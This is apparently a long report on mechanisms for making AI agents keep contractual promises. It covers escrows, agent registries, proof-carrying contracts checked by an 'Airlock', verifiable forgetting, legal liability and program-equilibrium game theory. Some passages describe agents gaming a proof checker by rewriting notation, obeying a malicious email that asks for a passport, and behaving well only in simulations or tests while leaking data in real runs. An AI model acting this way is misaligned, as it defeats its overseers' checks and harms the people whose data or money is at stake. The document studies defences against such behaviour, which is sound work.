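In the mid-1990s, the computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed building the terms of a contract into the machinery that carries it out, and called the result a smart contract. Szabo's simplest example was a vending machine, which gives a drink to anyone who pays and is safe as long as breaking it open costs more than the coins inside are worth. A more ambitious example was a car bought on credit, with a digital key that stops working if the buyer misses a payment. Szabo noted that the system should not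 switch the car off at full speed on a motorway, so the contract needs exceptions.

Such a contract has to run on a computer that neither side can tamper with. Blockchains such as Ethereum, which launched in 2015, come close to providing one. Thousands of computers run the same program and have to agree on the result, so neither party can change the rules alone or take back money that the program holds.

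The computers run the code as written, including its mistakes. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, and drained about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency. Most of the network then agreed to alter the blockchain so that investors could recover their money. People can therefore override a smart contract if enough of them act together, but a retailer can't expect them to do so over a 500-euro dispute.

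A smart contract can move only the assets it controls, and it can react only to facts that someone has recorded on the blockchain. It could take the carrier's deposit after a breach of clause 1, but it couldn't block the query or detect the breach by itself.

### An escrow for clause 3

In an escrow, a third party holds money until it is clear who should receive it. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard way for a smart contract to do this for jobs between agents. Suppose the retailer offers 500 euros for the delivery plan:

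1. The retailer's agent opens a job, naming the carrier's agent as the provider and a third party as the evaluator.
2. The retailer's agent deposits 500 euros' worth of digital tokens in the smart contract.
3. The carrier's agent files the plan in the retailer's planning system and submits a hash of it to the smart contract.
4. The evaluator examines the plan. If it marks the job as completed, the smart contract pays the carrier. If it rejects the work, or the job expires, the retailer gets the money back.

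The job should expire some time after 18:00 so the evaluator can still judge a plan that arrives at the last minute. According to Ethereum's page on the standard, many jobs need only locked funds, submitted work and one party to confirm that the work is done.

A carrier that files nothing loses only its fee. A developer made this objection in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, while promoting a product that requires agents to post a bond. The declaration's original terms also require a bond, because the carrier forfeits 500 euros if the plan is missing. The parties could create one by swapping roles, so that the carrier's agent deposits the money and the retailer's agent submits a claim that the plan is missing. If the evaluator confirmed the claim, the retailer would receive the 500 euros, which gives it a motive to make false claims. The swap also changes who benefits if the evaluator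 never responds, because an expired job would now return the money to the carrier.

The smart contract has no access to the planning system, so it relies on the report of the evaluator, which acts as an oracle (a service that supplies outside facts to a blockchain). A retailer acting as the evaluator can reject a good plan, use it anyway and keep the fee, while a carrier in that role can approve an empty file. The developer in the forum also objected that a rejection is final even when the evaluator is dishonest. Using several evaluators would help only if they don't collude or copy one another's mistakes.

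A signed receipt from the planning system would make the report easier to check. But it might prove only that a file arrived at 17:42, whereas clause 3 requires a plan that covers every order. The evaluator therefore has to compare the plan with the order list, and should do so privately, because publishing either document on a public blockchain would reveal the addresses and break clause 4. *ERC-8183* lets the evaluator instead attach a hash as its reason, which a judge could later match to the full report.

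### Agent escrows and registries in use

Reported use of *ERC-8183* is still at the trial stage. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183* (2026), the operator of one evaluator reported in April that the evaluator was live on a test network, where tokens have no real value. In its first live case, the evaluator scored the provider 58 and rejected the work.

ERC-8004, a registry standard for agents on Ethereum and related blockchains, is further along. Lehmann (2026) reports in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* that the standard launched in late January and has more than 1.17 million registered services, although other trackers give very different totals. Each entry links to a file that describes the service and how to reach it, and anyone can rate the service from 0 to 100. A third component, which would let services publish evidence of their work, was still in development.

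Registration costs little, and most entries seem to be placeholders with no working agent behind them. The ratings are also hard to compare because one person may rate response time and another the quality of the work. An entry in this registry would help the retailer find the carrier's agent but would be weak evidence that the agent keeps its promises.

### Requiring a proof before each action

A payment system can enforce Clause 2 without waiting for an evaluator, by refusing any payment that would break the limit. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends this idea to any constraint that the parties can state precisely. The agent has to attach to every action it requests a mathematical proof that the action satisfies the constraint. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The untrusted agent has to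 find the proof, which may take a long search, while checking it is usually quick.

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a method from the 1990s in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run. Here the proof covers one action at a time, so the agent can change its plans as it goes and never has to explain its reasoning. A contract has six parts, written (Σ, C, View, 𝒯, ctrl, stop):

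| Part | Meaning | In a contract for clause 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Σ | All possible states of whatever the contract covers | Every possible ledger of payment orders, with the time and the contract's status |
| C | The constraint that must hold while the contract is active | The ledger's total is at most 2,000 euros |
| View | The part of the state that the agent can see | The current total |
| 𝒯 | The tools the agent may use | A payment tool |
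| ctrl | A routine that only the Airlock can run, which starts the contract and protects it between the agent's actions | Wait, or close the contract at the deadline |
| stop | A test of whether the contract is inactive | The status is something other than "ongoing" |

Each tool T has a set of permitted inputs, a routine that does the work, and a model of what the routine might do. The model is a relation D(i, s, s′) that holds if a call with input i, starting in state s, could pass through state s′ at some point. It must cover states that result from half-finished operations, errors, timeouts and anything other people might change during the call. It may include states that never occur in practice, but it must not leave out any that can.

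Suppose the agent has seen the view v and wants to call the tool with input i. The Airlock then works out what the agent has to prove, called the obligation. For every active state s that satisfies C and looks like v to the agent:

- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and
- C(s′) holds for every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds.

The second condition requires every outcome in the model to satisfy the constraint. Without the first condition, a model could list no outcomes for some call. The second condition would then be trivially true, and the agent could make that call even though nobody had described its effects.

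### Proving that a payment stays within the budget

Say the ledger shows 900 euros and the agent wants to hire extra vans for at most 1,100 euros. The payment tool adds an entry for 1,100 to the ledger before it asks the payment provider to issue the order. The model therefore allows two totals during the call, 900 before the new entry and 900 + 1,100 = 2,000 after it. Both are within the limit, so the agent can prove the obligation.

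If the cap is 1,200, the possible totals are 900 and 2,100. The second breaks the constraint, so the obligation is false and no correct proof exists. The payment doesn't go through, even if the van company would have charged only 1,000. In general, a payment capped at q is provable when the ledger's total plus q is no more than 2,000.

The tool records the payment first because the provider can charge the account as soon as it receives the order. If the tool recorded payments only after getting receipts, the ledger would omit money already committed. The drawback is that the tool never reduces an entry. If the first 900 euros in the ledger led to charges of only 700, the agent still can't use the other 200.

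What the agent can prove also depends on what it knows. If it knew only that the total was between 800 and 1,000 euros, its proof would have to cover a total of 1,000, so the highest cap it could prove would be 1,000.

Ciliberto and colleagues compare this with a fixed rule for a three-night trip with a budget of 2,000 euros. A limit of 600 euros a night keeps the trip within budget, but it also rules out spending 900 on the first night and 500 on each of the others, which totals 1,900. They prove that, for a given view and set of models, any safe rule permits only actions whose obligations are true, so the obligation is the least restrictive safe test. An agent may still fail to find a proof that exists, and then it can't take an action that is in fact perfectly safe.

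### How the Airlock runs

The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. Both parties can use attestation to check which Airlock software is running, so it doesn't matter much who hosts it. The Airlock works as follows:

1. It checks the evidence supplied for the contract's assumptions and runs ctrl once. The contract starts only if everything is in place, such as money in escrow.
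2. It publishes a numbered view of the current state.
3. The agent submits a request that names a tool, an input and the view it relied on, together with a proof and a number n. The proof must remain valid if ctrl runs up to n times before the action.
4. The Airlock writes out the obligation itself and checks the proof against it, while ctrl keeps running.
5. If the proof is correct and ctrl has run no more than n times since that view, the Airlock performs the action once. If the proof fails, the agent receives an error message and can try again.
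6. The Airlock runs ctrl again and, if the contract is still active, returns to step 2.

The Airlock performs one action at a time, and each proof has to use a view published after the previous action. Two payments of 1,500 euros therefore can't both pass using the same old total.

The ctrl routine handles costs that grow while the agent does nothing. Suppose the agent rents computers for route planning at 10 euros a minute, and shutting them down can take 20 minutes. When the bill is 1,700 euros, the contract has to reserve another 200 for the shutdown, for a total of 1,900. In this example, a formula from Ciliberto and colleagues allows ctrl to wait up to 10 more minutes before starting the shutdown.

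### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees rest on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only proofs of true statements |
| Coverage | The tool models include every state that can actually occur |
| Control | ctrl starts the contract in a state that satisfies C and never breaks C afterwards |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock follows the steps above exactly |
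| Fidelity | The recorded state stays a valid description of the world |
| Adequacy | Whenever the recorded state satisfies C, the world is safe in the sense the parties specified |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the protected system only through actions the Airlock performs |

The first theorem states that C holds from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. It requires only sound checking, coverage, control and execution integrity. The proof is by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies C, and ctrl preserves C by assumption. Each action also preserves C, because the agent has proved that every outcome in the model satisfies C, and coverage means the real outcome is in the model.

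Under the same four assumptions, a second theorem limits a standard contract to three outcomes: it never starts, the agent proves that it has reached the agreed goal and the Airlock settles the contract, or ctrl terminates it. For clause 3, the goal could be a confirmation from the planning system, and settlement could release the carrier's 500 euros without further approval from the retailer. If the deadline came first, the Airlock would pay the money to the retailer. The theorem guarantees only that the Airlock pays out the money according to the rules, so a plan might still never arrive.

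Adding fidelity and adequacy extends the result from the Airlock's records to the world, so actual charges also stay within 2,000 euros. Adding isolation makes the result hold for every agent, including one built to cheat. The parties therefore don't have to inspect the agent, because they can check coverage and fidelity without it. The final theorem also guarantees that a contract with a deadline starts to settle or terminate by then.

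### What the parties still have to trust

The parties still have to trust the tool models. If the payment provider lets merchants exceed a cap by 5%, an agent could commit 2,000 euros and cost the retailer 2,100. In that case, the ledger should record each cap plus 5%. Isolation is just as important, because an agent that also has the card number can spend money the ledger never records.

Outside reports also remain a problem. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an authentic hotel confirmation, which proves that the booking service sent it but not that the hotel will hold the room. A contract that releases money on such a confirmation depends on the booking service, just as an escrow depends on its evaluator.

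The formal clauses may also fail to capture what the parties meant. A travel contract could require a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match. If clause 3 were carelessly worded, the carrier's agent might satisfy it with a file that lists every order but assigns no vans. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI agents to look for such cases before anyone signs. For requirements that are hard to formalise, the parties can appoint a fixed judge, such as a particular model with a particular prompt.

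A correct proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have exploited a proof-submission system by changing its notation. An agent could use this trick to replace a difficult obligation with "True" and prove that instead. The Airlock avoids this by forming the statement from the agreed definitions and ignoring any version the agent supplies.

Clause 4 shows the method's strength and its limits. In the travel example, a malicious email persuades the agent to send a passport to a fake visa office. The Airlock blocks the message because the recipient isn't on the approved list, so it doesn't need to detect the deception. The agent also never sees the passport's contents. The carrier could use a similar design, in which a trusted tool calculates driving times from the addresses, the agent plans with order numbers, and the Airlock sends the addresses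 to the drivers.

An agent that sees the addresses is harder to contain. If it uses a language model hosted by another company, that company receives the addresses even if the Airlock checks every action. The constraint C also applies to only one state at a time. Detecting an address coded into a van's departure time would require comparing two runs, which C can't express.

It is not yet clear whether agents can do useful work under these conditions. Ciliberto and colleagues formalised their results in Lean, a system for writing and checking proofs, but they report no evaluation of practical use. They suggest measuring whether contracts capture what the parties intended, whether agents find proofs in time, and how many resources the process uses. They also suggest counting blocked actions, because an Airlock could achieve a perfect safety record by blocking everything. Their theory currently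 covers only one agent under one contract.

### Committing to forget

The carrier's agent can't sell an address in hour 25 if it no longer has the address. Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen and done. In Schlegel and Sun's model, a player can take an imaginary pill that permanently removes chosen memories, and the other players can see that it took the pill. For an AI agent, secure hardware that deletes data would serve the same purpose.

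One of their examples shows how forgetting can replace a promise. A shop sells to the same customer on two days. The customer values the product equally on both days, and the shop knows only that this value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers the first day, its best strategy is to charge 0.3 that day and 0.6 the next day if the customer bought. Customers anticipate this, so those who value the product at between 0.3 and 0.6 wait until the second day, when they can still buy it for 0.3. The shop earns 0.45 on average. If it visibly forgets each customer, it can charge 0.5 on both days and earn 0.5 on average.

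The retailer has a similar worry. Its order database shows how urgently it needs deliveries, and the carrier could use this information to charge more next time. The carrier might get access to the database more easily if it could later prove that its agent had forgotten the data.

Schlegel and Sun also apply forgetting to a problem described by the economist Kenneth Arrow. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it, the buyer already has it. If the buyer's agent can commit to forget whatever it doesn't buy, the seller can safely let it look. The retailer could likewise let the carrier's agent examine the tables before the two sides agree on terms, and have the hardware delete everything if they don't agree.

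For clause 4, deletion would largely remove the need to monitor the agent for years after the job. But, like attestation, it doesn't cover the copies that the drivers and the dispatch system receive. The agent could also leak an address before the deletion. Deletion can destroy evidence the retailer would need to prove a breach, so the retailer should keep its own copy of the access log. Schlegel and Sun argue from worked examples and don't test an agent that forgets. Their scheme also shares the known weaknesses of secure hardware.

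### Who is liable when an agent breaks a promise

An AI agent can't pay compensation, so a legal claim has to be against a person or company. In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Information Service (2024) describes as covering AI, smart contracts and deals between machines. A model law is a template, so it has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

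Under UNCITRAL's text, courts can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system to take that action. The carrier therefore couldn't disown its agent's signature, and it couldn't escape the contract merely by showing that the agent did something unexpected.

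An optional article makes an exception for obvious errors. Suppose the carrier's agent promises to forfeit 500,000 euros instead of 500. The retailer couldn't rely on the promise if the carrier could not reasonably have expected its agent to make it and the retailer knew, or should have known, that the carrier didn't expect it. A counterparty's agent should therefore question an offer that looks too good.

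The model law determines whose action it was and leaves the consequences to other law. It applies between the parties to the contract, so it doesn't settle whether the carrier could recover its losses from the company that built the model. The customers aren't parties to the declaration either, but EU data protection law gives them their own rights if someone misuses their addresses, and they may have claims against the retailer as well as the carrier.

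Ciliberto and colleagues point out that legal obligations don't by themselves give an agent a reason to care about a breach. But liability can influence the carrier, which chooses the agent, writes its instructions and decides how carefully to test it. Liability can also cover the failure of a technical safeguard. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption, so that, for example, a payment provider would bear the loss if it ignored its own caps.

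Legal backing is weak because lawsuits are expensive. Nobody would spend 5,000 euros on lawyers to recover 500 euros for a late plan, and a carrier that knows this has little reason to fear a lawsuit over clause 3. A large leak of addresses might justify a lawsuit, but the retailer would have to prove where the leak came from, and the carrier would need enough money to pay.

### The Legal Context Protocol

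Even a claim worth pursuing can fail if the parties disagree about which terms they accepted. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (2026) presents an open standard for recording the accepted terms. The association, which handles disputes outside court, launched the standard in June with the company Integra Ledger. The founding contributors include Google, IBM and Circle.

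According to the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a pre-launch draft, a service publishes a small file at a fixed location on its website. The only required entry is a link to the service's legal terms, which must be a separate document that anyone can download. Optional entries include a hash of the terms, a requirement to accept them explicitly and a dispute procedure.

In the launch version, an agent retrieves the terms before it commits and checks them against the hash quoted for that transaction. If it accepts them, the hash goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recompute the hash and show which terms applied without relying on the other's records. The parties can also choose which country's law governs the deal and who settles disputes.

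The database request involves no payment for access, so the carrier and retailer would have to attach the hash to something else, such as the 500-euro escrow for clause 3. The protocol also runs alongside a transaction without ever blocking it, so it can't prevent a breach. The American Arbitration Association states that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable" and only makes it provable.

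The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists four questions that a dispute over an agent's actions may raise: who is behind the action, on whose behalf they are acting, what they agreed to, and what authority the agent had. The protocol mainly answers the third. The association acknowledges in *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that the protocol doesn't resolve model mistakes or doubts about an agent's authority. The carrier and retailer would still need identity binding and a signed record of what each agent was authorised to agree to.

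For small, frequent deals, even arbitration can cost more than the amount in dispute. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* therefore suggests having a trusted intermediary compare what a party promised with what it delivered, before or around the time of payment. For clause 3, the intermediary would do much the same job as the escrow's evaluator. For clause 4, it could confirm that the carrier's agent had deleted its copy of the addresses, but it would have no delivery to inspect for evidence that someone had already sold them.

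## Committing by disclosing one's program

Deposits, arbitration and lawsuits take effect after a breach. An agent can also try to earn trust beforehand by letting its counterparty read the program that will act for it. If the carrier's agent does this, the retailer's agent can work out what the carrier's agent will do. If both sides disclose their programs, each program can base its decision on the contents of the other, much as the flexible lawyers in the divorce example respond to each other's type.

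### Games between programs

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, describes a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the others and outputs an action, and these actions determine the players' payoffs. In the simultaneous version of the database request, the retailer's program cooperates by opening the live database and defects by handing over a stale copy. The carrier's program cooperates by following the clauses and defects by selling the addresses. As before, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

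A program equilibrium is a set of programs, each able to read the others, such that no player gains by submitting a different one. In symbols, the programs (p₁, …, pₙ) are a program equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative program p′,

Uᵢ(p₁, …, p′, …, pₙ) ≤ Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ, …, pₙ)

Here p′ replaces pᵢ, and Uᵢ is player i's expected payoff after all the programs run. The definition makes sense only if every program finishes, so Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops.

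Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can sustain exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its min-max value, which is 1 for both players here.

To sustain a deal, all the players submit the same program text. It lists each player's agreed action and the actions the others would take to hold that player to its min-max value if it deviated. Each program can identify the player it acts for, and it compares the other programs' text with its own. If they all match, it takes its player's agreed action. If player 2's program differs, for example, it takes the action listed for its player in punishing player 2.

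The commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues achieve a similar result, but they also let the players share a lottery. The lottery does not change which payoffs are possible in the dilemma, though it can in other games. If two carriers both want the loading bay at nine o'clock and choose independently, they will sometimes send both vans or neither. They can use a shared coin toss to ensure that exactly one van goes.

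Tennenholtz's theorem, like that of Kalai and colleagues, gives no reason to expect good deals over bad ones. Two programs that ignore each other and always defect also form a program equilibrium, because neither player would gain by changing only their own program.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both sides submit it, each gets 3. If the carrier submits anything else, the retailer's program defects and the carrier gets at most 1. McAfee and Howard described this program in the 1980s, according to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

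Exact matching is fragile. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that one extra space is enough to make the match fail, as is rewriting the rule in an equivalent form, "if the two programs are different, defect, and otherwise cooperate". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) warn in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that a population of such programs would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

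The two companies could agree on a text beforehand. This is practical for a short module that makes a single decision, but much less so for whole agents that the companies build separately. Each program could also carry a list of approved counterparts, but then people have to do all the analysis before the programs meet.

A looser check is easier to fool. As Oesterheld remembers it, many programs in a tournament around 2014 searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

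### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so its choice depends on what the other program does rather than how that program is written.

As long as the proof system proves only true statements, this program never cooperates with one that defects. A carrier facing it can therefore never get 5, and gets at most 3.

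It is harder to see what happens when both sides submit such a program. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, and the other is waiting for a proof about the first. The answer comes from a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let A be the statement that the retailer's program cooperates and B the statement that the carrier's program does. Write □A for "there is a proof of A". The argument has five steps:

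1. The carrier's program cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A implies B. Likewise, □B implies A.
2. Together, these mean that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" also yields a proof of each part. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if "A and B" is provable, then it is true.
5. Löb's theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. With "A and B" as P, step 4 meets this condition, so the system can prove that both programs cooperate.

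Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument does not require the two programs to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues note that it still works if the programs are written in different programming languages, or even use different sets of axioms, provided the sets have enough in common.

Löb's theorem seems to produce a proof from nothing. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, explain how it does so. In outline, with P standing for "both programs cooperate":

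1. Construct a sentence S that says "if S is provable, then P". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, because it can check the proof. Combining this with what S says gives a proof of P.
3. We already know that if P is provable, P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
4. This is exactly what S says, so steps 2 and 3 amount to a proof of S.
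5. S is therefore provable, and by step 3 P is true. The system can carry out this whole argument itself, so it can prove P.

When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. A common reason was that each program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on forever. The proof avoids this regress by referring to itself.

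The same reasoning can lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. When two of these programs meet, the statement that both defect is self-fulfilling, so each finds a proof of it and defects. A designer who wants cooperation should therefore write a program that defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

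A real program can't search forever, so Critch and colleagues limit it to proofs of at most k characters. Using a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, they show that two such programs still cooperate if k is large enough. But the simplest search goes through every possible text in alphabetical order, and its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

They reply that the order of the search doesn't matter. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. The carrier could perhaps send a suggested proof along with its program, so that the retailer's program would only have to check it, which is much easier. Critch and colleagues left open whether a practical version could run on an ordinary computer, and how much the two programs could differ.

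For this program to cooperate, the other side must cooperate and its code must be simple enough for the proof to be found. If the carrier's code is too complicated, the search fails and the retailer's program defects, even if the carrier would have kept every clause. This puts honest companies with messy code at a disadvantage, but it also gives them a reason to write code that others can check.

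Barasz and colleagues see a different flaw in the program. It cooperates with one that cooperates unconditionally, when it could get 5 by defecting. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The retailer might not want this refinement, since its program would then give a stale copy to a carrier that promised unconditionally to keep the clauses.

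### Simulating the other program

The third program needs no proofs. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability e. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see what it would do against this one, and does the same.

Two such programs would simulate each other forever if they never cooperated outright. At each level of simulation, the program has a chance e of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. Every program above it then copies that choice, so both sides cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

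Suppose the carrier instead submits a program that always sells the addresses. The retailer's program cooperates with probability e, which gives the carrier 5, and otherwise copies the defection, which gives the carrier 1. The carrier's expected payoff is

5e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 4e

Honest cooperation yields 3 and constant defection yields 1 + 4e, so defecting yields no more than cooperating as long as e ≤ 0.5. A smaller e protects the retailer better but makes the simulations longer, since a chain contains 1/e program runs on average.

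| e | Average runs in a chain | A constant defector gets | The simulating program gets against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

A limit of 0.5 is too generous if the carrier can defect only some of the time. Suppose its program keeps the clauses with probability p, choosing afresh each time it runs. The retailer's program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p, and the carrier expects

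1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)p − (1 − e)p²

With e = 0.5, a carrier that flips a fair coin gets 3.125, slightly more than from full cooperation. Setting p to 1 is best for the carrier only if e is at most one third. Oesterheld's 2022 paper gives a limit of two thirds, but for a milder dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. With those payoffs, defecting part of the time brings no extra gain.

The method also requires that a program be unable to detect when it is being simulated. This holds in the formal game because the program receives the same input either way. A real agent might notice that its messages never get a reply or that the clock is wrong. It could then keep the clauses in every simulation and sell the addresses in the real run.

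### Do the three programs work together?

Two companies might adopt different programs. The table below shows what each one does against several opponents.

| Program | Reworded version of itself | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Proof search | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Simulation | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects with probability 1 − e |

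Oesterheld shows that the proof-searching and simulating programs also cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, the proof-searching program finds it and cooperates. The simulating program then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies the other program's move. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore guarantee that it does, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The exact-match program defects against both.

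This is good evidence that the two newer programs are more robust, though nobody has a settled definition of robustness. Oesterheld told Filan that one game theorist found the lack of a definition strange. Robustness is hard to define partly because the right response to a small deviation isn't obvious. If a carrier's program keeps the clauses 95% of the time, the retailer may not want to refuse it altogether.

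### Deals among three or more

Simulation gets harder when a third party joins. The central example in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) has three players, who could be a retailer and two carriers. A carrier that cooperates gives all three players 3, while one that defects gets 8 and gives the others nothing. The retailer can also transfer 3 from one carrier to the other. If both carriers cooperate and the retailer transfers nothing, everyone gets 6.

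A carrier that defects alone gets 11. If only the retailer or only the other carrier punishes it, it still gets 8, which is more than 6. Its payoff falls to 5 only if both punish it. The retailer's program therefore has to identify which carrier to punish. If it simulates one carrier at random and that carrier defects, the defection may be unprovoked or may be punishment of the other carrier.

If each of the three carriers' programs cooperates outright with probability e and otherwise simulates the other two, each simulation starts 2(1 − e) more on average. When e is below 0.5, that average exceeds one, so the simulations can multiply without end.

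Cooper and colleagues propose solving this with a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. The position of the first number below a threshold e determines how many imaginary earlier rounds a program considers. When a program simulates the others, it removes numbers from the start of the list, which places the simulated programs in earlier rounds. Every simulation therefore ends, and each program can identify who defected first. With this list, simulating programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its min-max value, including payoffs that need a shared lottery.

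Without shared random numbers, a version of the method still sustains cooperation among the retailer and the two carriers. But Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation alone can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem in this setting. Exactly which outcomes it can achieve is an open question.

### When programs know only part of the truth

A company may refuse to publish its whole program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that receive only a belief about their opponent, meaning a list of possible programs with a probability for each. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each actual program produces. The two extremes are Tennenholtz's game, in which the belief always identifies the opponent's program exactly, and the ordinary game, in which the belief is the same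 whatever program the opponent submits.

The proof-searching program adapts easily. It adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. Suppose the retailer's program assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to the carrier running versions 1, 2 and 3. If it can prove cooperation only for versions 1 and 2, the total is 80%, so it cooperates if its caution is 80% or lower. The program can now be cheated, because the carrier may be running version 3.

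One of their theorems shows that partial disclosure achieves nothing if both players have undetectable deviations. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but takes any action the player chooses. Program equilibria without randomisation then produce exactly the same outcomes as the original game's Nash equilibria without randomisation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

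If the retailer's program can't distinguish the carrier's program from a lookalike that sells the addresses, it will still open the database after a swap, so the carrier gains by swapping. For example, a retailer might see only how the carrier's program handles a fixed set of test orders. The carrier could submit a program that handles those orders properly and sells the addresses on all others. Tests are useful only if the program can't distinguish them from real orders.

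Duclaux and colleagues also formalized the theory in Lean, with a precisely defined proof system and machine-checked theorems about what pairs of programs do when they meet. One theorem shows, for this proof system, what happens when the proof-searching program meets its more trusting counterpart, a problem that Critch and colleagues had left open.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each of these two programs into the other. Duclaux and colleagues designed their proof system so that the same swap turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions against each other. The proof-searching program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the trusting program cooperates. This is an even worse result for the trusting program than the bad one it gets against a copy of itself.

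A few other outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When one program's choice depends on the other failing to find a proof, the first program may need to prove that failure, and nobody knows whether such a proof would fit within the same limit. For these cases, the Lean theorems state what would follow from each answer.

### Which equilibrium, and how much transparency?

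Duclaux and colleagues then ran experiments on eight programs, using a dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. Both players always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third is a single mixed equilibrium that gives each player 1.5.

Simulations can show which of the competing equilibria might emerge when programs that earn more than average become more common. In the first simulations, every population reached full cooperation. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. This is encouraging, but the result depends on which programs are available at the start. Companies also don't choose programs this way. Two companies may be able to agree on an equilibrium by talking, or may get stuck in a bad one because neither wants to publish its code first.

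The next experiments varied transparency, measured from 0 to 1 as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's belief removes. Full cooperation appeared suddenly at a threshold. With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it.

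More cautious programs needed more transparency. At a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for beliefs based on behaviour and 0.07 for those based on the text of the code. At a caution of 1, only full transparency was enough. Partial disclosure may therefore be enough for a retailer that accepts some risk, but it is of little use to one that insists on certainty.

These thresholds come from eight small programs and one game, so the exact figures don't apply to real agents. They also depend on an assumed answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths. Under the other answer, high transparency still supported full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always widens the range of possible outcomes. Extra information can expose a cheat, but it also changes what the other programs do.

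### Language models as readers of code

The retailer's agent may be a language model that judges the carrier's program by reading it, without a proof or an exact simulation. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how well models can do this with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model has to predict whether each strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

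They tested twelve models: Mistral Small, three versions of Qwen 2.5, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, and o4-mini. The highest accuracy was 88.0%, by o4-mini, on code without comments or informative class names. When a tool also replaced every other name with a meaningless string, o4-mini's accuracy fell only to 84.2%, so it was mostly following the logic of the code. Asking models to reason step by step helped a great deal, raising Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%. Strategies that make random choices were harder to predict.

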